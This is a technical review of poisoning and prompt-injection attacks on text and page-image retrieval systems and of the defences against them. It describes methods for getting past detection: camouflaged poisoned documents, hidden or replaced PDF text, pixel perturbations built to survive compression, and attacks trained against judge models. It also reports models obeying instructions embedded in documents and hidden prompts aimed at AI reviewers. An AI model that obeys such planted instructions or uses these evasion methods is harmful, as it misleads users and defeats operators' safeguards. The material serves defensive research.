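Jung and colleagues tested four attacks on text-based RAG against several of these checks. The three older attacks copy the target question into the poisoned document. PoisonedRAG adds a passage supporting the false answer and inserts ten such documents per question. PIA (prompt injection attack) inserts one document with an instruction to give the false answer. CorruptRAG inserts one document that presents the false answer as an update.

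The CamoDocs attack leaves the question out of its documents. Each of its ten documents joins a harmless passage on the subject to a passage containing the false answer. The attacker then swaps words in the harmless passages so that the ten documents' vectors spread out.

The table gives results for the generator Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Each figure is the share of 1,000 questions for which the system gave the false answer despite the check.

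| Check | PoisonedRAG | PIA | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query matching | 7.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 65.1% | 63.7% | 85.5% | 75.9% |
| Language-model filter | 60.0% | 31.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Outlier detection | 61.6% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 7.9% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

Query matching is a pattern search that runs after the user asks a question. A program compares the question with every stretch of similar length in each retrieved document and removes the document if any stretch is a close match. This kept the success rates of the three older attacks below 12% on all three question sets and all three open-weight generators. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy only slightly, by less than one percentage point on two of the question sets and by about three on the other. Attackers can reword the question, but a small language model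 that looked for paraphrases still kept the older attacks' success rates to 6–8%.

CamoDocs evades query matching by leaving out the question, but this makes the attack less successful on some datasets. Jung and colleagues compared it with a version that includes the question, testing both against a language-model filter that doesn't look for copied questions. Leaving the question out reduced the success rate from 62% to 36% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 29% on MS-MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into Bing, but made almost no difference on HotpotQA (71% against 73%). Query matching can therefore reduce the damage even when attackers know about it.

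The perplexity filter did badly partly because of its cut-off. To avoid removing genuine documents, Jung and colleagues set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any genuine document the searches returned, about 20,000. CamoDocs documents average about 400 when scored with GPT-2, a small language model. A lower cut-off might catch more of them, but it would also start to remove genuine documents with unusual text, such as lists of part numbers.

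A perplexity filter did no better in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 13 attacks on Natural Questions with and without the filter, and no success rate changed by more than four percentage points. For example, the success rate of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever's weights fell from 62% to 60%.

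The language-model filter is a safety model from OpenAI that reads each document with the question and judges whether the document is legitimate evidence. It worked best against PIA, whose documents contain an explicit instruction. It let through most documents that only state something false, presumably because they look like evidence and the filter has no independent source to check them against.

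Outlier detection removes the two most unusual of the five retrieved documents. With CamoDocs, about 94% of the retrieved documents were poisoned, so a genuine document could easily be the outlier.

### Why clustering works, and what it costs

TrustRAG is the only check in the table that substantially reduced all four attacks. It removes groups of retrieved documents whose vectors are unusually close together, as well as documents that conflict with what the model already knows. The grouping step exploits a constraint on any attacker who inserts several documents for one question:

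$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-q\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j-c\rVert^2+\lVert c-q\rVert^2$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the vectors of the poisoned documents, $c$ is their average and $q$ is the question's vector. The left side is the documents' average squared distance from the question. The first term on the right is their spread, the average squared distance from $c$. The last term can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the distance from the question. Moving the documents closer to the question to improve their ranking therefore forces them closer to one another.

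CamoDocs spreads its documents' vectors as far as this limit allows. In tests against TrustRAG, adding the word swaps that spread the vectors raised the attack's success rate from 11.5% to 28.7%.

The same equation holds for a retriever that stores one vector per page image, so a defender could look for clusters of poisoned pages too. But a single document doesn't form a cluster. Against TrustRAG, CorruptRAG succeeded 30% of the time with one document and only 8% with ten near-copies. Researchers who attack page-image systems usually insert one page.

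TrustRAG can also remove most of the evidence a system needs. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have seen in training. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% the model scored with no documents. Changing the cut-off never raised accuracy above 13%. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37% of questions without documents, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%.

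This makes TrustRAG look better on older question sets than it would in a company archive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it held all 13 attacks to 6% or less. A company's internal reports are more like NeoQA, because a model is unlikely to know their contents already.

Neither study measured version comparison or human review. A reviewer might well catch CamoDocs, since one of its sample documents describes a music album with stray references to Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell. Duplicate removal needs care, because genuine documents that repeat the same fact help protect the answer, and deleting them merely for the repetition would weaken that protection. When Zhang and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%.

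How much protection a defender loses by giving up these checks therefore depends on the attack. Query matching would probably stop a page that repeats the expected question, and a language-model filter would stop some pages that contain instructions for the model. A page that states a falsehood in new wording would pass most of the checks. None of the word-based checks would catch an ordinary page with slightly altered pixels, because its text layer would be unchanged.

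### Words that only the software reads

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page and, separately, information about which characters the drawn shapes represent. A viewer follows the drawing instructions, while a text extractor relies on the character information. The PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make them disagree, which fall into four families:

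- Hidden text is in the file but not visible on the page. It may be white on white, transparent, outside the page's edge, underneath another object, or set to a drawing mode that leaves no mark.
- Replaced text uses features meant for accessibility and copying. The page might show the word "SAFE" while the extractor returns "FRAUD".
- A reading-order split stores words in a different order from the one a reader would follow. In a table, this can attach a number to the wrong label.
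- A font-decoding split leaves out or scrambles information about a font, so extractors have to guess the characters and get different results.

Liu and Ming tested these methods on seven commercial AI services that accept PDFs. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods worked on each service. The result depended mainly on the software that converted the file, and the same model could receive different text from the same PDF in different products. They inserted only false claims, so the test did not measure whether the models would obey hidden instructions.

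Filters that look for hidden text can't catch replaced text, because everything on the page is visible. Liu and Ming found that existing safety filters covered only some kinds of hidden text. Their own scanner, which inspects the file's structure, flagged all 25 methods, but they tested it on the examples in their own benchmark, so its performance on new methods is unknown.

Extraction also discards the evidence a text filter would need. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) added hidden instructions to copies of ordinary one-page PDFs. PromptGuard, a classifier for malicious instructions, missed many of them when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used information from the file, such as the text's position and colour, correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set.

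Those files were synthetic, which can make test results misleading. A simple word-frequency model scored perfectly on them but failed checks for shortcuts, so it had probably learned traces of how the researchers made the files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their own detector would work broadly on real documents.

Hidden text can also get past human review, because in most products a user sees the page and not the extracted string. Approving the page therefore doesn't mean approving what the model will read. The people who hid instructions in the 18 manuscripts relied on this, using white or microscopic text. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) sorts the instructions into four types: requests for praise, requests for acceptance, requests for both, and detailed outlines of a favourable review.

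It is less clear how well such instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real prompts and found no convincing effect. The model still mentioned weaknesses when told not to, and it gave the paper a very high rating even without the prompt. A review, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported. The effect seems to depend on the model, the paper and the wording, so one failed prompt doesn't show that the method is harmless.

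*IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that review committees add invisible text to papers to counter reviewers who give the papers to a chatbot. Reviewers could strip out text objects that look unusual, so the method aligns each hidden object with the visible text above it. An attacker could align hidden text in the same way to get past a filter that looks for text in odd places.

### Which tricks survive when the page becomes a picture?

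A page-image system renders each page as an image and discards the character information, so most hidden text never reaches the retriever or the generator. The table shows what should happen to each kind of trick.

| Trick | Extracted text | Rendered picture |
|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | Usually includes it | Leaves no trace |
| Text outside the page or fully covered | Often includes it | Leaves no trace |
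| Replaced characters or words | May give the false version | Shows the visible version |
| Scrambled reading order | May give the wrong order | Keeps the visible layout |
| Microscopic text | Usually includes it | Leaves a few pixels, rarely legible |
| Very faint text | Usually includes it | Keeps a slight difference in colour |
| A message in the first letters of each line | Includes it | Includes it |
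| A visible false statement | Includes it | Includes it |

Whether tiny text stays legible in a screenshot depends on the image's resolution. DSE resizes a page to 1,344 pixels in height, so on an A4 page a one-point font is about 1.6 pixels high, too small to form legible letters, while a ten-point font is about 16 pixels high. A generator that receives a higher-resolution copy of the page might read text that the retriever could not.

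Very faint text is more troublesome because rendering doesn't remove it. Letters with a value of 250 on a pure white background (255) differ from it by only 5 levels, less than the 8 levels that Shereen and colleagues allowed for their barely visible pixel changes. A vision-language model may or may not be able to read such text.

Converting a document to page screenshots preserves any manipulation in its visible text. In one study cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, AI reviewers scored papers an average of 0.45 points higher after rewriting that left the scientific content unchanged. The new wording would still appear in screenshots of those papers.

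Systems also have to render pages consistently. Liu and Ming tested one web service that exposed extracted text from longer PDFs but not from short ones, perhaps because it switched to text extraction to handle the length. An operator who adds a text fallback to a page-image system could reintroduce the same vulnerability.

### Three reasons why a page may have no text to check

A born-digital PDF, such as a report exported from a word processor, still has its text layer even if the index ignores it. An operator who keeps the file can extract that text and run the usual checks, even years after indexing the page. But the generator reads the page image, which those checks don't examine. An attacker could put a false chart above a harmless text layer, or use replaced text so that a false sentence on the page is extracted as a harmless one. To find the mismatch, the operator also has to read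 the image, for example with OCR, which the next section covers.

A scan starts out as a picture and may never have had a text layer. A text-based system would have to create one by OCR before indexing the page. A system that indexes page images doesn't need that step, so there may be no transcript to inspect. Some scanning software adds an invisible text layer to make files searchable, so a filter that rejected every PDF with invisible text would reject many legitimate scans.

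A system loses the text layer permanently only when it keeps only a screenshot and the source is gone. This could happen if it captures a web page as a screenshot and the site later changes or closes. OCR can still transcribe the visible words, with some errors, but it can't recover the original characters, the links or the structure of the file. An operator can avoid this by storing the source file with the screenshot.

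### Can the vectors be turned back into a page?

An operator who has also lost the page image, or an intruder who has obtained only the index, has only the vectors. Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained an image generator to redraw pages from such an index, using about 683,000 public pages and their vectors. The generator turns random noise into a page in 50 steps, guided by the stored vectors. The index keeps the vectors in row order, which also gives the generator the rough position of each piece of text.

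The researchers tried the attack on three ways of storing the vectors. They checked how closely a redrawn page resembled its source by using the redrawn page as a search query over 19,252 pages.

| What the attacker had | Words recovered | Numbers, capitalised words and acronyms recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in their original order | 47% | 45% | 98.4% |
| Shuffled vectors, with the order restored by a model | 23% | 21% | 93.5% |
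| Vectors merged in groups, leaving a third as many | 8% | 4% | 1.1% |
| Only the most similar page in the training data | 23% | 15% | 19.9% |

The last row is a baseline, needed because pages of the same kind share many words. Shuffled vectors still reveal which page they came from, but they expose little of its wording beyond that baseline. Merging the vectors stopped this attack and kept about 99% of the search quality, although a better attack might succeed.

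The results also depend on the retriever. On a second retriever, the attack recovered only 8% of the words, less than the baseline, but the redrawn page could still be matched to its source 70% of the time. Liu, Zhang and Xiao conclude that operators should protect a stored index as carefully as the documents.

A redrawn page is a poor substitute for a text layer when a defender is looking for poisoning. In part of one table, the attack recovered 59 of 60 numbers correctly, but the researchers chose that page by inspection, so it may not be typical. The generator can also produce plausible text that was never on the page, and the researchers could not tell which parts of a redrawn page were correct. In the energy example, one wrong digit could make a genuine page look false or hide a false hour.

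An operator could still generate an image from a suspicious entry's vectors to get an idea of what kind of page it came from. But Liu, Zhang and Xiao tested only ordinary pages, and an attacker may have shifted a poisoned page's vectors so far that the generator draws something unrelated. Merging the vectors to protect confidential documents would remove this limited way of inspecting the index.

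## Can pages be checked before they enter a page-image index?

An operator can run OCR on each page before indexing it, then apply many of the checks used for text. These can expose a visible instruction, but they miss small pixel changes that leave the words intact, and a fluent false statement will usually pass. Other checks examine the pixels, the page's vectors or where the page came from. Researchers have tested very few of them on page-image retrieval.

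### Reading a page back with OCR

An operator can check a page before indexing it by rendering it as an image, running OCR on the image and applying text filters to the transcript. The system still computes the index vectors from the image and still gives the generator the image. If the system keeps the transcript, it can also check later whether the page copies a user's question.

In the energy example, a transcript of the page would expose a line asking the model to end every answer with "sunflower". But a sentence that gives the wrong hour would pass most text filters, and a false bar in a chart might not appear in the transcript.

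*Vis-Poison* includes a similar test on 180 poisoned photographs. GPT-5.4 described each one, and the researchers ran the descriptions through a detector for malicious instructions and a fact-checker that searches the web. Together these blocked 23%. The descriptions often covered the general scene and left out the altered detail. OCR should do better when the altered detail is a printed number, but a web search can't verify a company's unpublished figures.

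The pixel attacks are harder to catch this way. If no colour value changes by more than 8 levels, black letters stay nearly black on a nearly white background, so OCR should return the ordinary text. The margin attack by Zhuang and colleagues doesn't alter the words.

### How well OCR copes with poor pages

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) sorted 4,196 pages from a US Department of Energy archive by quality, transcribed them with two OCR models, and compared searching the transcripts with searching the page images. The table shows how often the right page was among the top five results for about 42,000 questions.

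| Page quality | Llama 3.2 transcripts | Nougat transcripts | Page images (ColQwen2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 64% | 30% | 41% |
| Good scan | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| Imperfect scan | 61% | 41% | 30% |
| Almost illegible | 59% | 30% | 31% |

With a strong OCR model, even transcripts of the worst pages remained useful for search. But this test did not measure how many characters the models got right, and a transcript can match a question despite many errors. Checking a dose or a date requires more accuracy, because one wrong digit can make the check give the wrong result.

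The comparison with page images may also favour text, because a text-only model wrote the questions and must have worked from some transcript of each page. On a ViDoRe collection, ColQwen2 found the right page for 67% of questions, while searching the transcripts found it for 41%, though ColQwen2 had been trained on similar questions.

In their study of instructions in rendered documents, Liu and colleagues found that a model can still follow an instruction that contains OCR errors. When they corrected the errors inside the instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B reproduced the attacker's exact marker 14 percentage points more often, but it attempted the requested action only about three points more often, which could be chance. The errors seem to damage exact strings more than general meaning, so an instruction classifier should tolerate them better than a search for fixed phrases would.

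Using a vision-language model for OCR adds another risk, because the model may follow instructions on the page instead of transcribing them. Liu and colleagues asked three models to copy out an instruction in a picture without following it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded in 91–98% of cases, Qwen in 67–76% and GPT-5-nano in 37–54%. Some failures were reading errors, but in others the model may have followed the instruction. When Qwen received the document as text, it followed the instruction to replace its answer, instead of copying it, in 89 of 90 cases. OCR software that only recognises characters doesn't have this weakness.

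### What OCR costs

Llama 3.2 took about six seconds to transcribe a page in Most and colleagues' tests, while ColQwen2 took 0.47 seconds to embed one. At those speeds, one machine would take about five and a half days to embed a million pages, or 75 days to embed and transcribe them. These are rough estimates because the two models ran on different hardware and an operator can divide the work among many machines.

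Read-back therefore gives up much of the time and convenience saved by using page images, but it keeps their accuracy on charts and complex layouts because the retriever and generator still use the picture. An OCR error also does less harm here than in a text pipeline, where it can make a page impossible to find. And a filter can work without the careful reconstruction of tables and reading order that a text index needs.

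To remove an instruction that OCR finds and keep the rest of the page, the operator has to erase it from the image before any model encodes the page. When Liu and colleagues blocked Qwen's access to the image patches containing an instruction to add a marker, the instruction's success rate fell only from 53% to 47%, because the vision encoder had already spread the instruction to other patches. Deleting the matching patch vectors from a page-image index could fail for the same reason, though this experiment tested a generator, not a retriever.

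### When OCR and the generator read different words

Read-back fails if the generator can read text that the OCR software misses, and very faint text may be one example. Chen and colleagues printed an instruction on document images and gradually reduced its contrast with the background. When the instruction was nearly the same color as the background, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped following it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed it in 77% of cases, compared with 85% at full contrast. Gemini also followed 76% of instructions in letters only 8 pixels high.

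Chen and colleagues did not test whether OCR software could read the faint versions. If it can't, a page could have a clean transcript and still control Gemini. An operator can check by running the same kind of test on their own OCR software.

Unusual layouts can also help an attacker get text past a check. In *TYPO* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, mirrored and vertical text often got past a check that combined OCR with a safety classifier, though people could still read it. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) cites earlier work in which altered pixels fooled OCR software. Running two different OCR programs would make this harder, since the attacker would have to fool both.

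Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of OCR read-back on current generators. They had GPT-5-mini transcribe document images with an attack printed on them, then gave the generator both the image and the transcript. In the filtered versions, GPT-5-mini also left out any malicious instructions it detected. The table shows how often the generator issued the attacker's command to a software tool.

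| What the generator received | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Picture and filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Picture, filtered transcript and a warning about instructions found only in the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Picture and unfiltered transcript, with a warning before and after it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

These rates don't measure how often GPT-5-mini noticed the instruction, because the generator saw the picture either way. A check at indexing might work better, since it would keep a flagged page out of the index. But the attacker optimised the instructions against undefended models and had no chance to adapt to the OCR step.

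### Comparing the text layer, the transcript and the vectors

A PDF with a text layer gives the operator two versions of its words, one from the file and one from OCR. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that reads only one may miss an attack that appears only in the other. Comparing the two would expose white text and replaced text.

An overall similarity score between a page's OCR text and its text layer can't reliably separate tampered pages from legitimate ones. If an attacker replaces one number on a 400-word page, the two versions still agree on 99.75% of the words. A legitimate page with a busy chart may agree much less, because OCR also reads labels inside pictures, which the text layer lacks. The program therefore needs to align the two versions and examine each difference, especially in numbers and names. OCR errors will cause false alarms, and an attacker can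 avoid the comparison by submitting a scan with no text layer.

This comparison doesn't check the page's vectors, which determine when the retriever returns it. The operator can check those by looking for pages that rank highly for queries about subjects their text doesn't mention.

Suppose a hospital has an index of 1,000 pages, and someone adds a catering page that lists menus and delivery times. To test the new page, the operator runs a query about the maximum daily dose of a drug through the page-image retriever and through a text retriever that searches the OCR transcripts. The ranks below are invented for illustration.

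| Page | Rank by picture | Rank by transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Catering page | 1 | 870 |
| The drug's information leaflet | 2 | 1 |
| Chart of doses by body weight | 3 | 210 |

The catering page has no words about medicines, so its first-place ranking is suspicious and the operator can hold it for review. But the dosage chart also ranks much higher by picture than by transcript, and a page-image index is meant to find pages like that. A large gap between the two rankings is therefore a reason for a person to review the page, but it doesn't prove an attack.

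The operator also has to choose the test queries without knowing what the attacker is targeting. Past queries may not include one about dosage. The operator could instead have a language model write a question for every page already in the index, which would cover each subject where a poisoned page has to outrank a genuine one.

This check suits the pixel attacks by Zhuang et al. and Shereen et al., which started from irrelevant pages. A real attacker could start from a page about dosage, or print a false dose, and the page's words would then agree with its vectors. Nobody seems to have published a test of this check on page-image retrieval.

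### Do the attacker's pixels reach the models?

A hidden pixel change works only if enough of it reaches the retriever and the generator, which depends on how the page enters the system.

| What the attacker submits | What the system does | Do the exact pixels survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A lossless image, such as a PNG, at the model's input size | Passes it on | Yes |
| A lossless image of another size | Resizes it | No, but the attacker can plan for this |
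| A PDF page that consists of one large bitmap | Draws the bitmap at its own resolution | Nearly, if the resolutions match |
| A PDF page of text and line drawings | Draws the letters and lines itself | The file contains no pixel pattern to preserve |
| An image that the system saves again as a JPEG | Rounds away fine detail | No, but some of the effect may remain |

An operator can therefore block many pixel attacks by asking for original documents and rendering them, instead of accepting pictures of pages. But an attacker still controls the pixels of any bitmap inside an ordinary PDF, such as a logo or decorative border. Refusing all PDFs whose pages are full-page bitmaps would also exclude the archive's legitimate scans.

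Resizing can remove a lot of detail. ColPali uses a fixed-resolution encoder, according to *Structural Anchor Pruning* (2026), while retrievers built on Qwen2-VL can accept different resolutions. In the configuration that *Loud and Clear* (2026) describes, ColPali resizes every page to 448 by 448 pixels, whatever its original shape. An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch has about 1,654 by 2,339 pixels, so each pixel in the resized page replaces about 19 in the original. Noise that varies randomly from one pixel to the next would mostly average out.

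An attacker who knows the target size can avoid this by including the resizing step when calculating the gradient, since each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. But the retriever and generator may resize the same page differently, and then the changes have to still work after either resizing. The retriever that Liu, Zhang and Xiao attacked, for example, resizes pages to multiples of 32 pixels.

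Resizing can even create an attack. *Counterfeit Answers* describes earlier research on image-scaling attacks, in which an image becomes malicious only after software shrinks it. A reviewer who opens the full-size page would see a different image from the one the model receives. The operator should therefore inspect the resized copies as well, but OCR may fail on a page shrunk to 448 pixels in height, because ten-point type is then only about five pixels high.

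Rendering pages more coarsely can also weaken visible instructions. Liu and colleagues found that widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels and enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels each raised the rate at which Qwen replaced its answer by more than 25 percentage points. But the coarsest setting they tested also made the system less useful, lowering Qwen's score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2.

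### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine stripes. It then rounds the strength of each pattern:

$$\hat{c}=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/s)$$

Here $c$ is the original strength, $\hat{c}$ is the strength after compression, and $s$ is the step size, which is generally larger for fine patterns. Suppose $c$ is 23 and $s$ is 10. JPEG rounds the strength to 20. If an attacker raises 23 to 24, the result is still 20 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 26, the result is 30, so a change of 3 before compression becomes a change of 10 after it.

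Adversarial changes tend to consist of fine patterns, which JPEG compression removes most heavily. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined this in pictures altered to disrupt the training of image generators. After strong compression, the remaining changes looked like random error.

Shereen and colleagues did not test JPEG compression. The closest evidence from documents is in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), which altered figures in scientific papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers. One standard attack raised scores by an average of 12.2 points. The gain fell to 10.0 points after JPEG compression and to 8.9 points, about 73% of the original gain, after resizing and compression. Two other attacks kept about the same share of their effect after both steps.

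The same processing might work better against a poisoned page, because a page that narrowly ranks first could drop out of the results after losing a little of its effect, while a figure that loses a quarter of its effect still raises the score. The study did not test rendering the whole PDF as images.

Chen and colleagues tested visible instructions on document images. Strong JPEG compression reduced the attack's success from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5 and 24% on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 65% on Gemini. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the image reduced the rates to 4%, 25% and 57%, respectively. Many of the instructions probably survived because printed words are much coarser than hidden pixel changes.

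### Attackers who plan for processing

An attacker who expects compression or resizing can optimise the page for its average effect after processing:

$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the page, $L$ is the attacker's loss, and $T$ is the range of processing steps the attacker expects. At each update, the attacker applies a random step $t$ from this range before calculating the gradient. This method, called expectation over transformation, favours changes that still work after many kinds of processing.

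*Dithering Defense* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It includes a test of image search on photographs, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant images rank nearer the top. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the method that Shereen and colleagues adapted. SIA, another attack, applies random transformations to parts of the picture during optimisation.

| Processing | No attack | PGD | SIA |
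|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| JPEG | 84.6 | 82.7 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 75.0 |

JPEG compression almost completely undid the simple attack but did little against SIA. Blurring worked against both and hardly harmed ordinary searches, but the test images were photographs, and blurring a document can make small print illegible.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes another attack that relies on coarse structure instead of fine noise. The attack still succeeded in 70% of cases on average after JPEG compression. The test measured vision-language models' responses and did not involve search.

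JPEG compression therefore takes little compute but is unreliable. It could still make a page attack harder, because fewer patterns within the same perturbation budget work after several kinds of processing. Shereen and colleagues' attack often failed against ColPali even without processing. Testing ColPali and GME against an attack designed to survive compression would show how much protection compression still provides.

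Some operators could also remove an attacker's changes to a white background by setting every pixel value of 247 or above to 255. This would work if the attacker can change each value by at most 8 out of 255, but it would also erase very faint text. It wouldn't remove changes to letters, photographs or coloured backgrounds, and the paper in a scan is rarely pure white. Trimming the page's outer edge could remove a narrow margin of noise, but the attacker could then alter the page itself. Neither step seems to have a published test on page-image retrieval.

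Software that looks for signs of photo editing is unlikely to be a reliable check. In *Vis-Poison*, the forensic detector TruFor caught only 3.9% of the edited photographs at its default setting.

### Looking for unusual vectors

A universal attack should be easy to spot because its page comes up for so many queries. In Zhuang and colleagues' test on DSE, a page made with the direct method entered the top ten about 1,500 times, while the average page appeared there 0.03 times. An operator who runs a log of past queries against each new page would notice one that comes up this often.

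A targeted page may show nothing unusual in the same test, because the attacker designs it not to appear for unrelated queries. Testing against a query log would expose the page only if the log contained the targeted question or a similar one. Even then, ranking first for one query is normal for a useful page.

CLIP embeds page images and text queries in separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. This may help a defender detect a poisoned page, because a page that moves towards the queries leaves the region where other pages lie. ColPali and GME seem to have no such gap, so checking for these outliers would probably work best on CLIP, the retriever that operators have least reason to use.

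Comparing pages with each other can also reveal poisoned ones. If an attacker makes several poisoned pages from one screenshot, as Zhuang and colleagues did, and uses the margin method, their OCR transcripts should be almost identical while their vectors differ. This combination would be unusual for honest duplicates, but an attacker can avoid it by starting from different pages.

### Recording where pages come from

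Provenance records show who added or changed a page, when, and which source file or website it came from. An operator can use them to apply stricter checks to less trusted sources, though they can't show whether a page is true. For example, a company might index its own published reports immediately and hold pages from the public web until someone has reviewed them.

The record should include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel changes. This detects tampering after the page enters the system, but it doesn't help if the page was already malicious when it arrived, because the hash will match the malicious version.

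If the operator also keeps the source file and the rendering settings, a program can render the page again and compare it with the stored screenshot. A faint pattern across the stored screenshot would suggest that someone replaced it. Software updates can change how letters and lines look, so the program has to use the same renderer version or allow for small differences.

An insider with permission to upload documents can pass all these checks. But if someone later finds one poisoned page, the operator can use the record to trace it to an account and examine everything else that account added.

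## Can a poisoned page be caught after it has been retrieved?

A poisoned page that passes the checks at indexing may still fail to mislead anyone if the system weighs it against other pages or checks the answer. Shereen and colleagues tested three such defences against their white-box attack: retrieving more pages, having a model judge the answer, and rewording the query. For the first two, they also built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat the defence. They did not test a fourth defence, in which the system answers from each page separately and then takes a vote.

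### Retrieving five pages instead of one

Pages built for a system that passes along one page had no effect when the system passed along five, so Shereen and colleagues rebuilt the attack. During optimisation, they placed the altered page among four others drawn at random from a sample of 10% of the collection.

The table gives the mean answer scores of the rebuilt pages with the generator SmolVLM. Failed attacks score about zero or slightly below.

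| Retriever | Targeted, page given alone | Targeted, search returns five pages | Universal, page given alone | Universal, search returns five pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GME | 0.81 | −0.07 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| ColPali | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The attack recovered only with CLIP. With GME, the altered page could still control the answer when it was the only page, but not after a real search. With ColPali, the rebuilt page rarely controlled the answer even when it was the only page.

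CLIP's weakness as a retriever may explain the difference. On the AI collection, its top five included the relevant page for only 44% of test queries, compared with 94% for GME and 98% for ColPali. The four pages that CLIP returns alongside the poisoned one are therefore often as unhelpful as the random pages the attacker used to prepare the attack. GME and ColPali nearly always return a page with the correct answer, which the attacker did not prepare for. An attacker who prepared with the most relevant pages might do better.

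Shereen and colleagues rightly conclude that retrieving more pages does not guarantee robustness, but their results for the two modern retrievers are encouraging for the defender. This defence adds little overhead in a system that already passes several pages to its generator.

Passing more retrieved results to the model seems to do much less against visible false content than against hidden pixel changes. In *Vis-Poison*, passing on three photographs instead of one reduced the attack's average success rate only from 71% to 63%. The drop ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 to 11 for Llama 4 Maverick. A hidden pixel change can stop working when the rest of the input changes, but a false picture remains readable. However, the other photographs probably didn't contradict the false one, whereas a genuine page in a document search would.

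### Asking a model to judge the answer

In this defence, a vision-language model answers YES or NO to three questions: whether the retrieved pages are relevant to the query, whether the answer agrees with any of them, and whether the answer is relevant to the query.

The table shows how often each judge approved the results of targeted attacks. The ranges cover the three questions.

| Judge | Attack ignores the judge | Attack trained against other judges | Attack trained against this judge |
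|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0–1% | 0–1% | 79–87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1–3% | 1–3% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 22–63% | 20–63% | 99% |

As judges, InternVL3 and Qwen rejected almost everything until the attacker added a loss term that rewarded approval by the same judge. The universal attack gave similar results.

Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge can't make the system more robust, but this follows only for an attacker who has the judge's weights, because training against other judges brought no benefit. An operator could keep the choice of judge secret or use a commercial model with secret weights. The attacker could respond by training against every judge the operator might plausibly use, but that would make an already difficult optimisation harder.

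The adaptive results may also overstate the attacker's success. They include only the judges' verdicts, not whether the page still ranked first and produced the target answer. The printed prompt for the third question contains the query and the answer but no image, so altered pixels couldn't directly influence a judge given only that prompt. Either the judge received the image anyway, or the page changed the answer to something more relevant, which may not be what the attacker wanted.

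However, the attacks that weren't designed to fool the judge were easy to reject. They started from pages that were irrelevant to the query, and the target answer seems to have been a refusal to reply, which doesn't answer any question. In the energy example, a readable page that gives the false hour would probably pass all three tests. The page is about the right subject, "3 p.m." answers the question, and the answer agrees with the page. This holds even if four genuine pages give "noon", because the second test requires agreement with only one page. These judges check whether an answer fits the evidence, so they can't detect that the evidence is false.

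The published scores also cover only attacked answers. A judge that rejected everything would score perfectly, so an operator would first need to test how often the judge rejects answers that were not attacked. Three extra model calls per question would add to running costs.

### Rewording the query

An attacker optimises a page for particular words, so rewording each query before searching might disrupt the attack. Shereen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to reword the queries.

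The results for the universal attack changed little. In the targeted attack, the altered page still ranked first in every run with CLIP and in 80% of runs with GME. With ColPali and SmolVLM, the first-place rate fell from 60% (three of the five pages) to 20% (one page), and the top-five rate fell from 100% to 60%.

MaxSim may make ColPali more sensitive to how a query is worded, because the words in a rephrased query may no longer match the patches that the attacker altered. CLIP and GME represent the query as a single vector, which may move less when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

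The paper also says the effect on the answers is unchanged, but its tables can't establish this. Failed attacks score about 0.46 in the original targeted test and about −0.1 in the reworded one, so the two tests seem to use different target answers.

Rewording also makes ordinary searches slightly less accurate. On the AI collection, the share of queries for which the relevant page ranked first fell from 67% to 61% with ColPali and from 58% to 51% with GME.

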